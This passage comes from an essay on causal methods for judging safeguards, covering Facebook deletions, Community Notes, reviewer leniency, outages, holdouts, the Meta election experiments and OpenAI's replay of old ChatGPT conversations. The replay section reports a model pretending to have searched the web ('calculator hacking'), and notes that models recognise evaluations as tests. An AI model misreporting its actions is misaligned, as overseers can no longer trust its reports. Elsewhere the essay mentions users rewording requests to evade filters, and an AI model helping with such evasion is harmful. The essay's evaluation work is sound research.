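| Later rule-breaking in short threads | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Author's posts and comments over 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
| Author's rule-breaking over 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |

Short threads are those with 20 or fewer comments before the borderline one. The authors in the table hadn't broken the rules recently.

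Rule-breaking in short threads also fell by 0.88 when the researchers excluded the deleted comment's author, so deletion affected other people's behaviour too. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that it kept conversations from derailing, but the threads also became much shorter. If the number of comments falls by nearly half and the same share of them break the rules, rule-breaking falls by about 0.71, which is three-quarters of the measured reduction. Deletion seems mostly to have ended arguments early, and it's less certain that it improved the comments people still wrote.

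The effect on authors is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because it lasted after they resumed posting. Over 28 days, their total posting was only 2 below what it would otherwise have been, with an interval that includes zero, but their rule-breaking was still 0.19 lower. The researchers describe this effect as long-lasting, but each figure is a running total, so it includes any earlier reduction. The total reduction was 0.12 after one week, 0.20 after three and 0.19 after four. On these estimates, most of the improvement came in the first week and none in the fourth, although the intervals are too wide to say exactly when it stopped.

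Users with a recent violation also broke the rules less after a deletion, by 0.28 over 28 days. Facebook also suspended these users for one day, so that figure reflects the combined effect of the deletion and the suspension.

Deletion had no clear effect in threads that already had more than 20 comments, but this estimate is very imprecise, with an interval for later rule-breaking that runs from a fall of 3 to a rise of nearly 8. The estimate for hiding is much more precise. Over seven days, hiding a comment changed its author's rule-breaking by somewhere between −0.011 and +0.026, so any reduction was at most about a tenth of the estimate for deletion. One likely reason for the difference is that only deletion came with a warning. The warning may therefore account for most of deletion's effect, but the data can't separate the two because they always occurred together.

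Hiding could still have protected the people who never saw the hidden comments, but the study didn't measure this. Hiding also makes deletion look less effective than it is. Comments that score just below the deletion cut-off are already well above the cut-off for hiding, so the study compares deletion with hiding rather than with leaving the comment alone.

The design passed its checks. The number of comments didn't jump at either cut-off. The researchers also ran placebo tests on behaviour before the borderline comment, which a later deletion can't have affected, and found no differences. A harder problem is that the outcome was measured by Facebook's own systems, so someone who learns to phrase a threat so that the classifier misses it will appear to have reformed.

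### Community Notes on X

X lets volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm turns the ratings into a score that is high only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other find the note helpful. X shows a note to everyone once its score reaches 0.40, and below that only the volunteers see it. The company publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can recalculate the scores, which is rare for a moderation system.

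Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used this cut-off to test whether a public note leads people to delete their posts. They knew which posts had disappeared but not when, so they couldn't compare deletions before and after a note went up. A cut-off design doesn't need those dates. Among 81,877 posts whose notes scored between 0.3 and 0.5, the odds of deletion were 103% higher when the note was public. In their model, the share of deleted posts rose from about 9% to 17% at the cut-off, an increase of 86%.

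*Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (Gao, Zhang and Rui, 2025) reached the same conclusion with later data, and found that public notes also made users delete their posts sooner. Its estimate was smaller, perhaps because users had become used to the notes by then. Users were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with a hidden note, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, which says the study covered 264,600 posts from 2024 and early 2025. The finding that public notes make deletion more likely looks secure, but the effect could be anywhere from a one-third increase to a near doubling.

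Chuai had tried the same cut-off earlier with other coauthors. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no jump in a post's total retweets or likes at the cut-off. Much of the reason is that notes typically appear many hours after a post, when most of the sharing is over, so even a very effective note can't change the total much. In their 2024 study, Chuai and colleagues followed reposts minute by minute and compared posts with and without public notes. A note cut reposts made after it appeared by 62%, but total reposts by only 15%. The 2023 estimate for retweets has a margin of error of roughly 25% in either direction, so that study would usually have missed an effect of 15%.

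#### A cut-off that leaks

Scores change as new ratings come in, so the cut-off doesn't cleanly separate notes the public saw from notes it didn't. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, recalculated final scores and checked which notes X had ever shown to the public. X had shown more than 90% of notes with final scores above 0.40, but also many, though fewer than half, of those between 0.35 and 0.38. Between 0.39 and 0.40 it had shown 78%, because X lets a public note's score fall to 0.39 before taking the note down. The number of notes in that band was also unusual. A count check would flag this, although the cause was X's own rule rather than anyone gaming the score.

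Chuai and colleagues left out scores from 0.39 to 0.40 but otherwise assumed that the cut-off cleanly separated posts with a public note from posts without one. If some posts in their comparison group had carried a public note for a while, the true effect on deletion is probably larger than they estimated. Deletions could also bias the estimate in either direction, because volunteers may stop rating a note once the author deletes the post, which freezes the note's score. The outcome would then influence the score, which would violate an assumption of the design.

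Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether volunteers are more likely to write a second note if X publishes their first. They used the fuzzy version of the design, dropped scores within 0.01 of the cut-off, and used a software-selected bandwidth of 0.065. They estimated that publication raised the chance of a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%, but the interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5.

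They also repeated a simpler version of the analysis at false cut-offs, where nothing happens to a note. The estimates were −2.0 points at 0.30, −1.9 at 0.35 and +3.2 at 0.45, compared with +5.0 at the real cut-off. The estimate at the real cut-off is the largest, but not by enough to rule out chance. Publication may well encourage volunteers, but the nearly 10,000 notes close to the cut-off were too few to show whether it does.

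### Strict and lenient reviewers

Human reviewers decide cases without a numerical cut-off, and some are stricter than others. If cases are assigned to reviewers at random, some people are more likely to escape a penalty because they got a more lenient reviewer. The reviewer can then serve as an instrumental variable, a source of near-random variation that affects the outcome only through the treatment, in this case the penalty.

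Suppose a company's software flags accounts for possible fraud and sends each one to whichever reviewer is free. Two reviewers get 1,000 accounts each, and the company later counts how many of the account owners are reported by victims for fraud, on any service.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bans | 600 | 400 | +200 |
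| Owners reported for fraud | 300 | 340 | −40 |

Comparing banned owners with the others would be misleading, because both reviewers ban the people who look most dangerous. Comparing the reviewers avoids this. Their accounts were alike on average, so the strict reviewer's 200 extra bans must have caused the 40 fewer reports:

effect of a ban = (difference in outcomes) / (difference in the share banned) = −0.04 / 0.20 = −0.20

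Each extra ban lowered the chance of a later report by 20 percentage points. When there are many reviewers, researchers measure a reviewer's strictness in each case from that reviewer's other cases, so that the case's own result doesn't affect the measure.

The estimate depends on four conditions. First, the reviewers must differ clearly in how often they ban people. If the gap were 2 percentage points instead of 20, the calculation would multiply any chance difference between their caseloads by 50. Second, the company must assign cases to reviewers at random. Sending the hardest cases to the most experienced reviewer breaks this condition.

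Third, the reviewer must affect the outcome only through the ban. If the strict reviewer also sends sterner warnings to the people she doesn't ban, the estimated effect of the bans will include the effect of those warnings.

The fourth condition is that the strict reviewer must ban everyone the lenient one would ban. Suppose instead that she bans 250 suspected scammers whom he would spare, while he bans 50 suspected identity thieves whom she would spare. The gap is still 200 bans. If a ban prevents a report in 20% of the scam cases and 60% of the identity theft cases, her extra bans prevent 50 reports and his prevent 30. Dividing the difference of 20 reports by 200 bans gives an estimated effect of 10 percentage points, which is smaller than the true effect in either group.

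When all four conditions hold, the result applies only to the 200 accounts on which the reviewers disagree, not to the 400 that both would ban or the 400 that both would leave alone. Economists call this kind of estimate a local average treatment effect. The fuzzy cut-off on Facebook also gives one, for comments that Facebook deletes only if they score above the cut-off. The cases that staff can't agree on are often the ones a company most wants to know about. But banning obvious criminals may prevent far more fraud, and this method can't measure how much.

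The method also requires a record of every case a reviewer saw, including those the reviewer took no action on. A company that assigns cases through a queue has such a record. Volunteer moderators on a forum usually choose what to read, so you can't tell from a list of their removals who is lenient.

### Late removals on ChangeMyView

Researchers can also use occasional delays in forum moderation. ChangeMyView is a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examined whether removing a comment improves the commenter's later behaviour.

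The first analysis was an interrupted time series of each author's ten comments before and after a removal, covering 2,752 removals. Nearly every measure improved afterwards, with authors breaking fewer rules, swearing less, commenting more often and changing more people's minds. But people tend to break rules when they are angriest, and most would have calmed down anyway, so the time series can't separate the effect of the removal from that of calming down.

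About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. This allows a difference-in-differences design in which everyone has broken a rule. Suppose Ann and Bob each post a comment that breaks a rule, and a moderator removes Ann's after three hours and Bob's after three hours and twenty minutes. Both write another comment after two hours and again after three hours and ten minutes. By the second time, both have had equally long to calm down, but only Ann has had a comment removed. If her behaviour improves more than Bob's, the removal is the likely cause.

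Srinivasan and colleagues matched 1,139 such pairs within the discussion where the violation happened and 775 in other discussions on the forum. Removal made the next comment less likely to break a rule in both settings. They found no good evidence that it reduced swearing or made commenters more persuasive or more involved. Most of the improvements in the time series may therefore have had causes other than moderation.

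The controls mattered a great deal. In an early version of the analysis without them, rule-breaking eventually seemed to go up after a removal.

The finding on rule-breaking is plausible but not very strong. In both settings it was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, and the researchers, who call the study exploratory, also tested several other measures. The finding covers only the next comment, and only people who kept posting between the violation and the removal, a group that broke more rules than other authors. People whose comments moderators removed left the forum somewhat more often than others, and the study can't include those who left.

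It also assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to the author's behaviour. Moderators may deal with the worst comments first, in which case Ann's comment was probably worse than Bob's. Choosing pairs with nearly equal delays limits this problem, and the two groups broke rules at similar rates before the first removal.

The Facebook study, with a different design and far more data, also found that people break fewer rules after a deletion, which makes both results more believable. It couldn't have used delays, because automated systems act at once. An AI company could use delays only where human staff make the decision, as with some account bans.

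### When a safeguard stops working

Sometimes a safeguard breaks, and everyone goes without it for a few hours or days. Nobody schedules a breakdown in response to a run of bad incidents, so its timing is less suspect than a policy change's. The end of a breakdown gives researchers a second date to test, as Replika's restoration of role-play did, and repeated breakdowns give them several more.

ClueBot NG is a program that automatically undoes vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia. It went down four times in the first half of 2011, for several days to several weeks each time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) found that bad edits took almost twice as long to undo during these outages. At first a smaller share of edits was undone, but other tools and human editors eventually caught up.

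The bot's main contribution was therefore speed. If Geiger and Halfaker had counted only how much vandalism was eventually removed, they could have concluded that Wikipedia hardly needed the bot. But the longer vandalism stays up, the more readers see it. On a page with 60 readers an hour, vandalism that lasts 20 minutes instead of 10 reaches 20 people instead of 10. An outage measures what a safeguard adds to everything else that is still working, and on Wikipedia many other defences were still working.

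A short outage may understate the effect of removing the bot permanently. Volunteers can work harder for two weeks, but perhaps not for a year, and vandals may need time to discover that nobody is stopping them.

If users notice the outage, their reaction becomes part of the result. Scammers who hear that a filter is down may save up their messages and send them all at once, which makes the filter look more valuable than it is on an ordinary day. Cautious users may stay away, which makes it look less valuable. In May 2025, Community Notes disappeared from X for a short time, and the number of people contributing notes dropped to 57% of its usual level. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors aren't motivated only by publication, but they point out that the people who carried on may not have realised their notes were invisible. The 57% figure is hard to interpret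 without knowing who noticed the outage.

Outages caused by overload are worse still, because whatever caused the overload can also cause harm. Suppose a chatbot normally gives 20 harmful replies an hour with its filter on. A shocking news story triples the traffic, the filter crashes, and the chatbot gives 150 harmful replies in an hour. Comparing the two hours suggests that the filter prevents 130 harmful replies an hour. But with triple the traffic, the chatbot would have given about 60 even if the filter had worked, so the crash accounts for at most about 90. If the story also led a larger share of users to ask about violence, the crash accounts for fewer than that, and simply adjusting for traffic won't correct the estimate.

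An outage caused by a faulty software update on a quiet night makes a much better natural experiment. Researchers can check that traffic was normal just before the failure and compare those hours with the same hours in other weeks. They also need a record of harm that doesn't depend on the part that failed. Wikipedia keeps every edit, so Geiger and Halfaker could later see what happened while the bot was down. If a company uses the same classifier to filter messages and count harmful ones, its failure stops both, and the hours without protection are missing from the data.

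## Randomised experiments and replayed conversations

A company can randomly choose which users get its filter first and compare them with the users who are still waiting, rather than wait for the filter to break. Random choice ensures that exposure has nothing to do with how much danger people were in, whereas researchers using a natural experiment have to argue that this is true. The groups will still differ a little by chance, but researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce, which they couldn't do for Italian and Spanish programmers in the week before Easter.

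### Three ways to draw lots

A holdout group consists of randomly chosen users who get a safeguard later than everyone else. Suppose a chatbot company gives a new filter to 1.9 million users and holds it back from 100,000 others for eight weeks. It runs its safety classifier silently on the holdout group. In those weeks, 2.0% of the holdout group and 1.8% of the other users send a high-risk message. The estimated effect is −0.2 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of a gap due to luck, is

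√(0.020 × 0.980 / 100,000 + 0.018 × 0.982 / 1,900,000) ≈ 0.00045

That is 0.045 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.29 to −0.11. The calculation needs no assumption about trends.

A holdout is less reliable for measuring a filter's effect on scammers. Someone with several accounts can move to one that the filter doesn't cover, which raises the count in the holdout group and makes the filter look better than it is. The victims may not use the chatbot at all. For this kind of harm, a company can release the filter to whole countries or cities in random order. Change.org chose to make Australia wait for its petition-writing tool. If the order had been random, an election or a holiday would have been as likely to fall in an early country as in a late one.

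But a lottery among very few places can provide only weak evidence. There are 20 ways to pick three early countries out of six, so even if the safeguard had no effect, the three early countries would all improve more than the three late ones one time in 20.

The third option suits protections that people switch on themselves, such as parental controls. The company leaves the choice to parents but sends a prompt to a random half of them. Suppose 15% of the prompted parents and 5% of the others switch the controls on, and that 3.8% of teenagers in the first group and 4.0% in the second have a conversation with signs of self-harm. The calculation is the same as for strict and lenient reviewers:

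effect of the controls = −0.002 / 0.10 = −0.02

The controls lower the risk by 2 percentage points for teenagers whose parents switched them on because of the prompt. Using the prompt to estimate the effect avoids comparing cautious parents with careless ones. This method fails if the prompt also leads parents to talk to their children about chatbots, because the estimate then includes the effect of those conversations.

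Researchers can also randomise within a single task. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly decided at each step of an AI agent's work whether to intervene, for example by reviewing the agent's next action.

### Leaving people without protection

One objection to a holdout is that it leaves some people unprotected. A company that believes its self-harm filter works can hardly justify withholding it from 100,000 people to get a better estimate of its effect.

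One reply is that the company often doesn't know whether a safeguard helps. Doctors accept randomised trials when it is uncertain which treatment is better, and the same uncertainty applies to some safeguards. Replika's removal of erotic role-play upset many users, and an abrupt refusal might drive away someone who would otherwise have kept talking and called a crisis line. This argument doesn't apply to every safeguard, since a chatbot clearly shouldn't explain suicide methods to a teenager. In such cases a company can give everyone the basic protection and randomise the details, such as the wording of a message.

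Limited capacity can also justify random assignment. If 2,000 accounts a day need a human reviewer and the staff can handle 500, then 1,500 will go without review however the company chooses among them. Choosing at random among equally urgent cases is at least as fair as taking them in order of arrival, and it gives researchers a comparison group. This argument is much stronger for safeguards that need staff time than for software, which a company can usually give to everyone at little extra cost.

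Researchers can also ask for consent, but the people who agree may be unusual. One experiment that paid people to leave Facebook temporarily ended up with a sample of 19,857 from 10.6 million invitations, or fewer than two people per thousand. People willing to go without a self-harm filter could be even less typical, and the sample might leave out most of the people the filter is meant to protect.

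### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest published set of experiments on platform design ran around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics worked with researchers at Meta, registered their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over the text, and Meta couldn't block any results. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta's influence over the agenda reduced the researchers' independence.

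Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users took part, according to *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed people fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. They reduced these posts rather than increasing them to limit ethical concerns, because earlier research had linked such posts to polarisation. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid people to deactivate their accounts.

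| Change | Sample | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook, plus an Instagram sample | Less time on the platforms, more untrustworthy content | No significant change in polarisation |
| No reshared posts | 193,880 people who agreed to take part | Untrustworthy news sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5% | No significant change in polarisation |
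| Fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded content was 36.2%, against 53.7% in the control group | No measurable change on eight measures |
| Deactivated account | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | Less political participation, mainly online | Polarisation close to unchanged |

The deactivation experiment was an encouragement design. A random 27% of participants could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 for one week. Some people logged back in anyway, so Allcott and colleagues used the lottery as an instrumental variable. They scored each person's absence as

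D = (average use in the control group − own use) / (average use in the control group)

where use is the share of days on which someone used the platform. If the control group used Facebook on 80% of days and one person on 20%, that person's D is 0.75.

Deactivation had almost no effect on voter turnout or on whether people saw the election as legitimate. It may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but this result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

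These null results show that a large change in what people see can leave their political attitudes almost unchanged, at least for some weeks. A chatbot company that measured only the content of its replies could therefore wrongly conclude that a change in the replies had changed its users' attitudes. But the null results don't exclude small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not a change of 0.05.

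Broad attitudes may also be the wrong thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no effect on general well-being. That study recommended asking people about specific experiences. Asking chatbot users whether the chatbot gave them frightening medical advice last week may detect more than asking how satisfied they are with life.

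#### Mood before and after Facebook

Studies of mood did find effects of around 0.05 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, 2025) reports that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook before the 2020 election, and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines the result of a 2022 French trial with those of earlier trials and estimates a gain of 0.05.

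The natural experiment on Facebook's arrival at American colleges found a somewhat larger effect in the same direction. Two quite different designs therefore indicate that Facebook makes people feel slightly worse on average.

The effect sizes aren't really comparable, though. The colleges study followed students in the mid-2000s whose friends all got Facebook at about the same time. The trials took individual adults off Facebook while their friends stayed on it, so they couldn't measure harm from other people's use. On politics, Allcott and colleagues similarly note that removing Facebook altogether could change how people get information and what news outlets cover.

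### A feed that changed during the experiment

Guess and colleagues found that Facebook's usual algorithm showed people 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed did. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so for part of it the control group's algorithmic feed had stricter measures against misinformation than normal. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes.

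Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower from 3 November to the following March. They concluded that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of the algorithm's advantage.

How much the emergency changes contributed depends on how long they applied. Suppose untrustworthy sources supplied 10% of the newest-first feed. The published 41% advantage would then put the algorithm's figure at 5.9%. If the emergency changes lowered that figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 7.8% without them (5.9 / 0.76), and the algorithm's advantage would shrink to 22%. If the changes applied only from 3 November, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the advantage would shrink to about 32%. On either assumption, the algorithm still does better than the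 newest-first feed, but by less than the published figure.

This correction is rough because the two groups of researchers defined untrustworthy content differently, and because the 24% comes from a before-and-after comparison around an election, when the supply of misinformation was also changing. The emergency changes may also have affected the newest-first feed, if people passed on fewer false stories because fewer had reached them.

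Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues don't think this caveat is enough, because the system changed during the experiment. *Science*, which published the original study, wrote in an editorial that the emergency measures may have swayed the study's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

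Random assignment made the two groups alike, so the study gives a fair estimate of how the newest-first feed compared with the feed Meta was running that autumn. But it's a poor guide to how the newest-first feed compares with Facebook's usual feed in an ordinary month. This criticism applies less to the other election experiments. Both groups in the like-minded experiment used the algorithmic feed, so the emergency changes reached everyone, and most of the deactivation experiment took place before 3 November.

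The same thing could easily happen with a chatbot. Suppose a company withholds a new filter from some users and then releases a model that refuses more requests. The model catches much of what the filter would have caught, so the filter starts to look useless. The comparison is still fair, but it now measures the filter's effect with the new model, so the company should estimate the effect separately for each model. Outsiders can do this only if they know when each change was made. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect.

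### Switching an algorithm on and off

A later experiment suggests another reason for the null results. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could run an experiment without X's cooperation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

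Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it.

Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see in the chronological feed. If that is right, the Facebook experiment's null result doesn't show that the algorithm had never affected anyone's views.

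Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which wasn't the default, so another possible explanation is that these people respond to algorithms differently from others. The lottery decided who switched within each group, but people had sorted themselves into the groups beforehand. The data on whom people followed support the researchers' explanation but don't rule out this one.

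Removing an AI feature may not undo what it has already done. A company that wants to know whether a limit on romantic conversations protects new users should therefore test it on new users. An experiment on people who have had an AI partner for a year would instead measure the effect of restricting an established relationship, and could well find that the limit causes distress.

Outside researchers have also run randomised experiments without asking the platforms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank posts for 9,386 people on three platforms over six months, with five alternative algorithms. Hostility between supporters of rival parties fell on average. This seems to conflict with the null results from Facebook, but the experiment lasted twice as long and tested different algorithms. Northwestern University (2026) describes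 an experiment on the social network Bluesky in which two alternative feeds exposed people to less contentious content without making their experience worse. Researchers could probably also use a browser extension to add a warning to a chatbot's website, though it wouldn't reach people who use the phone app.

### Warnings for people who search for abuse material

Ahmia, a search engine for the anonymous network Tor, blocks searches for child sexual abuse material and shows a page that links to an anonymous self-help programme. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of that page affects how many people click through to the programme.

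The trial used eight messages about the harm to children, the law, self-control or the searcher's own distress, along with a neutral one. For 70 days from 1 September 2025, Ahmia showed one fixed message a day in rotation, except on every tenth day, when it picked a message at random for each search. Every message linked to the programme, so nobody went without the offer of help. This largely avoids the ethical objection, but it means the trial can't measure the effect of showing a warning compared with showing none.

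The trial is especially useful because it applies three designs to the same safeguard.

| Comparison | What differed besides the wording | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages on the same day | Nothing systematic | +12% to +76% against the neutral message |
| Messages on different days | The day | +11% to +60% against the neutral message |
| Before and after the new pages | Layout and time of year | About doubled |

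The two comparisons between messages agree well. A message about harm to children worked best in both, and distress messages had the smallest effects. The before-and-after estimate is larger. The click rate rose from 8.73% in the 70 days before the campaign to 15.67% during it, but on the random days even the neutral message had a rate of 12.17%. About half of the rise therefore appeared without any persuasive wording. The researchers tentatively attribute this to Ahmia's redesign of the page, which put the self-help programme first.

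An interrupted time series alone would have shown a sudden, convincing jump with no earlier trend, and a reader could have credited all of it to the messages. The jump was real, but the reader would have been wrong about which part of the change caused it, and a longer baseline wouldn't have helped.

Ahmia showed 162,873 warnings on the random days, but it doesn't track individuals, so nobody knows how many people saw them. One person could search 20 times and see several different messages. The margins of error were calculated as if the warnings were independent, so they are probably too narrow. Someone who was influenced by one message but clicked when another appeared would also make the messages' effects look more similar than they were.

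Clicking doesn't mean that someone got help. The odds that a search triggered a warning, an outcome closer to harm, were 8% lower after the launch, but the interval ran from 25% lower to 13% higher. The researchers needed the rotated days to compare messages on this outcome, because a message randomly chosen after a search can't have affected that search. They found no difference between the messages. The new pages seem to have sent more people towards help, but there's no good evidence that they reduced searching.

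### Replaying old conversations with a new model

All these experiments expose real people to a change. OpenAI has developed a way to test a model before anyone uses it, published in July 2026 as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove details that identify users, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. A language model grader checks these replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the results to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. After the release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real conversations and compares the rates.

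For the chatbot's reply, replaying conversations avoids what Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers can see what both models write in the same conversation, so differences between users can't confound the comparison.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last release, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the release. They compared the forecasts with estimates from difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past, and with the assumption that the rates would not change.

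| Test | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, prohibited content that changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 correct | Difficult prompts: 7 of 13 correct |
| Closer forecast for GPT-5.4, prohibited content | 6 of 9 | Difficult prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Closer forecast for GPT-5.4, all categories | 11 of 20 | No change: 9 of 20 |
| Closer forecast for GPT-5.4, categories that changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | No change: 3 of 11 |

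Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Across releases and categories, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast that only ranked them correctly would also score well. A forecast that assumes no change is harder to beat. The simulation didn't beat it overall, but it was much more accurate when something had changed a lot, which is when a company most needs a forecast.

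The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the live product. They suspect such differences arose mainly because they generated the replies with a different system from the one ChatGPT uses, which they have since corrected. The method would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

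Replays are harder for a model to recognise as tests than ordinary evaluations are. When asked to tell tests from real use, a model labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. It labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary evaluations as tests.

#### What users would have done next

The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show whether a user who is refused rephrases the request, leaves, or phones a friend. It therefore covers only the first of the four levels of outcome between a chatbot and an injury.

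A replay can overstate even the reduction in bad replies, because it misses users who rephrase a refused request. Suppose 10,000 users ask for something dangerous. The old model complies with 400 of them and the new one with 100, so the replay shows a 75% reduction. If 120 of the 300 newly refused users try again in different words and half of them succeed, the new model complies with 160 users in total, and the real reduction is 60%.

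Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in early tests. They also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4, and compared the results with replays on older conversations. Differences between the two could come from changes in how people talk to the new model, but also from news, seasons and anything else that changed in the meantime. The rates in the two sets of replays differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most, so user adaptation probably didn't ruin the forecasts for these models, which were fairly similar to one another. Adaptation could matter more when a safeguard blocks a whole category of requests that people badly want answered.

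The method can also miss very rare failures. One that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of 1 million. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attachments, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime may well be in that last group. Researchers outside OpenAI can try the method on public collections of chats, but the results are less accurate.

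A replay and a holdout complement each other. Researchers can use a replay to rule out, with few resources, a filter that hardly changes the replies or makes them worse, before any user is exposed to it. They can then use a holdout to see how people respond.

### When a laboratory result carries over

Laboratory trials include people, but in an artificial setting. Typically, some participants get an AI system, others don't, and both groups attempt the same task. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies. All but one of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised, and the median sample was 110 people. Seven looked at worst-case misuse, such as help for an attacker.

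The experts' complaints are mostly about conditions outside the trial. A company may update the model halfway through, and people in the control group can open a chatbot on their phones. One expert said that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A company deciding whether to release a model without a filter usually wants to know the latter.

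*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials. It advises researchers to fix the model version and state which people, tasks, settings and systems a result should apply to. It treats a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. Fixing the version makes the result easier to interpret, but the company may have withdrawn that version by the time people read the study.

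A result is most likely to apply outside the experiment when the participants resemble the people at risk, the product is nearly the same, and both groups have the alternatives they would normally have. It also depends on which outcome is measured. Raters were impressed by Change.org's tool, but it did not increase support for petitions.

For misuse, the biggest problem is that people blocked by one chatbot can use something else. Suppose novices in a laboratory complete a dangerous task 30% of the time with an unfiltered chatbot and 10% with a filtered one. The filter lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points if nobody can use anything else. If half of the people it would have stopped could succeed with another company's model, the real-world reduction is 10 points. Paskov and colleagues list natural experiments and phased rollouts among the remedies for the weaknesses of laboratory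 trials. A rollout would at least let people look for another model, but researchers would still need data from outside the company to count those who found one.

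## Measuring harm when it is rare or hidden by the safeguard

Every research design needs a count of harm, and a safeguard can change the count without changing the harm. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful replies a day, and its company counts them with a safety classifier. A new filter blocks 80 of the requests that led to these replies. Users reword 50 of the blocked requests so that neither the filter nor the classifier recognises them, and get harmful replies. The company now counts 20 harmful replies a day, a fall of 80%, but the real number is 70, a fall of 30%.

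A filter that blocks requests before the model replies also leaves no replies to examine, so nobody can tell from the output log whether the blocked requests were dangerous. The company can check by keeping the blocked requests and having the model answer a sample of them offline.

Companies also adjust the classifiers. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was changing the thresholds. Lower thresholds raise the count of flagged messages even as protection improves. A count of cases confirmed by staff also depends on how fast they work. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. If reviewers get through 500 cases a day and confirm half, they will record 250 a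 day whether the classifier flags 1,000 or 2,000.

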